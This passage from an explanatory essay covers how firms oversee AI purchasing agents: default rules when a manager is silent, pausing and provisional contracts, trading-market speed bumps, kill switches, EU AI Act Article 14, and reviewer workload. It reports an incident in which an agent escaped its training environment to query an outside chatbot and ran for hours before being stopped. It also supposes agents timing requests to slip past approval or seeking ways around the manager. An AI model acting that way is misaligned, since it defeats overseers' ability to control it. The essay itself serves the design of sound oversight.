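The agent needs a rule for what to do if the manager doesn't reply within a set time. In the contract example, treating silence as consent earns the firm $4,000 on average, and treating it as refusal earns nothing. Treating silence as consent makes money on average as long as the chance of a loss is below one third. But the agent estimates that chance, and the manager's reply was supposed to check the estimate.

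If unanswered requests are approved by default, an overloaded manager's daily backlog of 160 requests goes through without anyone considering it. An agent could also submit a request at 6 p.m. on a Friday to get approval for something the manager would refuse. Refusing by default avoids both problems, but the firm can lose 160 good purchases a day, and the agent may lengthen the queue by resending the same requests. The default should therefore be refusal, except for small purchases that the firm can return.

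Auto mode uses refusal when there is nobody to consult. If the agent reaches the limit on refused actions while running unattended, the program ends the session.

### Making the wait cost less

Pausing the agent removes most of its subjective time during the wait, though the wait itself is just as long. It also stops the agent from spending the night looking for a way around the manager. The firm has to check prices and stock again before carrying out an approved purchase, and it should make sure the pause covers any other agents the first one has started.

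A provisional step lets the deal go ahead while the manager considers it. Suppose the supplier allows the firm to cancel within two days for a $500 fee. The agent can sign at once, and the manager can cancel if the contract is bad. This arrangement is worth 0.8 × $10,000 − 0.2 × $500 = $7,900 on average. For an agent with k = 1,000 that discounts on its own clock, waiting a day for approval is worth $6,976.

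The calculation fails if the manager answers on the third day, so the cancellation period has to be longer than the longest wait for approval. Some steps can't be reversed, whatever the contract allows. For example, a supplier can't forget the firm's confidential designs once it has seen them. The firm should occasionally cancel a few harmless orders to check that cancellation works.

The easiest measure is to instruct the agent in its prompt to treat waiting as no loss. This sets the agent's strategic patience, but some models ignore such instructions. If the instruction works, it can increase the manager's workload, because an agent that loses nothing by waiting or asking does best to ask whenever it has the slightest doubt. The manager might then receive 1,000 requests a day instead of 400.

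The instruction should therefore put a price on the manager's time. Two minutes at $60 an hour costs $2. An agent that counts this cost, and could lose $20,000 on a contract, will ask the manager only if it estimates the chance of that loss to be above 1 in 10,000. The agent also has to know when quotes expire, because waiting past that point may lose the whole deal.

### What happened when markets slowed traders down

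Financial exchanges have the most experience with limiting the advantage of speed. Most process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. When news raises the value of a share, fast traders race to buy at the old price before sellers can withdraw their offers.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studies two investments that follow the same American share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. Whenever one price moved first, a trader could profit by buying the cheaper investment and selling the more expensive one. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed. Traders spent heavily on faster equipment to compete with one another for the same profits.

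"The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race" proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and then trades them all at a single price. A trader who is one millisecond faster than a rival gains from that speed only if the news arrives in the last millisecond of the interval, which happens about 1% of the time. Otherwise, both traders get their orders in and have to compete on price.

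*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) measured such races on the London Stock Exchange, using records that included orders that arrived too late. A large company's shares had about one race a minute, often decided by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The races accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. The researchers estimated from existing trades, not from a trial, that eliminating the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%.

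Several exchanges have tried a simpler method, the speed bump, which delays incoming orders. The American exchange IEX delays them by 350 millionths of a second, mainly by sending them through a long coil of cable. TSX Alpha in Canada introduced a random delay of one to three milliseconds in 2015 but exempted certain orders that offered prices to other traders. The traders who placed those orders could change their prices before a delayed order arrived.

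Researchers disagree about how Alpha's delay affected the wider market. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that traders who offered prices on Alpha earned more while costs rose on other exchanges. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson, Andrews and colleagues, 2018), a Bank of Canada study, found no evidence that trading costs changed across the market as a whole. Alpha changed its fees when it introduced the delay, which makes the delay's effect harder to isolate.

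Alpha's exemption resembles a rule that the manager must approve the agent's counteroffers but not its acceptances. In both cases, the delay affects one kind of message and gives an advantage to whoever sends the other kind. If the agent and the supplier instead exchange offers only at 10 a.m. each day, a rejection by either side delays the next offer by one day. Two equally patient sides then split the surplus evenly, however quickly either can draft a contract.

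Fixed intervals don't correct a difference in patience. An agent with k = 18 that discounts on its own clock would still get only about 5% under the formula. An agent that can prepare offers faster than the supplier would also lose that advantage, and its share would fall from 60% to 50%. The closest match to a batch auction is a fixed time at which an AI buyer compares all the proposals it has received.

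### Stopping an agent that is already running

Approval sometimes fails, so the firm also needs to be able to stop the agent quickly. As a benchmark, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, reports that the company can stop a model's output in a research job within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Thirty-five seconds is almost ten hours of the model's own time at k = 1,000, and ten and a half minutes at k = 18. At Astra's rate of about 140 turns an hour, an agent would take one or two more actions in that time.

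OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that does this. It is separate from the programs that individual researchers write, so a stop doesn't depend on them remembering to include one. If the system fails, the models' output also stops. OpenAI attributes the 35-second delay to stored permissions that take time to expire, and is trying to reduce it to zero.

The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to intervene. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reported on an agent that found a gap in its training environment on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. At k = 1,000,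 that delay would be 104 days.

Even if someone had ordered a 35-second halt as soon as they saw the alert, the agent would have been online for more than 15 minutes. Faster detection and clear authority to stop the agent reduce this exposure more than a faster switch does. A firm can also cap the agent's hourly spending.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems in use. The people responsible must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. The article doesn't specify how quickly the system must stop or how many decisions one person may review.

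Article 14 doesn't apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Cooley. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. An agent that buys machine parts would not normally count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants would.

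### Whether delay helps people think

Developers mostly treat the time an agent spends waiting for approval as a drawback. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes than those who don't. Customers chose whether to use the mode, so part of the difference may come from who adopts it.

Stanford Law School's *Cognitive Escrow* argues that the wait for an AI's answer can be useful. It suggests that software could use the wait to ask the person to reconsider the question or check their assumptions, which they have no time to do if the answer comes almost at once. The essay doesn't test whether people would use the time well.

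An experiment suggests that slowing an agent down could make a manager trust it more without making the manager check it more carefully. NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better* describes how Felicia Fang-Yi Tan and Oded Nov gave 240 people a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to answer. People rated the slower answers as more thoughtful and useful, but the delay did not significantly change how they used the chatbot.

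The workload matters as well as the time. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth writes that people who supervise AI can lose concentration because they have too much to check or too little to do. He cites a survey of 1,488 workers in which those who had to oversee AI closely reported 12% more mental fatigue. Cutting the manager's requests from 400 to two a day could prevent overload but leave the manager with too little to do to stay attentive.

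Dividing L into the time a request spends in the queue and the time someone spends reviewing it resolves much of the dispute. If the manager takes a day to answer but only two minutes to read the request, it sits unread for the other 23 hours and 58 minutes. Shortening that wait doesn't affect the manager's judgement, but shortening the review may make it much worse. Suppose a contract has a 5% chance of losing $20,000, and reading it for ten minutes instead of two raises the manager's chance of noticing the problem from 50% to 90%. The extra eight minutes cost $8 and save $400 on average.

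### One agent from start to finish

Suppose a purchasing agent with k = 18 sends 400 requests a day. Its manager approves every counteroffer, which takes a day. The times in the firm's logs match those in the supplier's contract, and the supplier discounts at 5% a year.

The firm doesn't know which clock the agent's impatience follows, so it calculates the agent's share of the surplus for both clocks. The ranges in brackets show the shares after the correction from the bargaining experiments, which moves each share towards an equal split.

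| Agent's impatience | Manager approves every counteroffer | Manager approves a price range in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year on its own clock | 0.2% (28–38%) | 8% (31–40%) |
| 5% a year by the wall clock | 4% (30–39%) | 60% (52–54%) |

If the agent discounts delays according to its own clock, neither the price range nor an instruction to use the firm's discount rate helps much alone. Together they raise the agent's share by 14 to 26 percentage points, or $140 to $260 of a $1,000 surplus, so the firm adopts both.

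About 300 of the 400 requests are orders below $500 from known suppliers, which the manager approves in advance up to a daily total. An automatic reviewer handles another 80. The remaining 20 go to the manager, who spends ten minutes on each, or three hours and 20 minutes in all. The manager also checks a random 20 of the other 380, at two minutes each, which brings the total to four hours.

Suppose 1% of the 80 daily requests are harmful. If the automatic reviewer misses 17% of those, as it did in Anthropic's 52 cases, one gets through about every seven working days. A tired person who catches 5% would let through almost four a week. The 17% miss rate comes from programming work, so the firm should measure the rate on its own requests. It also plants two bad requests a week among the manager's 100 to find out how many the manager catches.

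The manager reviews requests at 11 a.m. and 4 p.m., so the longest weekday wait is 19 hours. Under the waiting condition, an agent that discounts on its own clock and sees a $10,000 gain with a 0.1% chance of losing $20,000 will wait up to 19.5 hours. That is just long enough for a weekday, but not for the 67 hours from Friday afternoon to Monday morning. If the instruction to use the firm's rate has worked, the agent will wait up to 15 days, which easily covers the weekend.

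The firm can test this with its own records by comparing how often the agent asks about similar purchases on Friday afternoons and Monday mornings. If it asks less often on Fridays, it is still impatient. The firm can then pause the agent over the weekend, or have its payment system reject any large contract the manager hasn't signed, so that approval no longer depends on the agent's willingness to wait.

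The firm should repeat the calculation when it replaces the agent. At k = 1,000, an agent that discounts on its own clock would wait at most 21 minutes in the same case, less than the gap between the manager's two daily reviews. If the firm pauses the agent for all but ten seconds of every hour, the limit rises to about five days.
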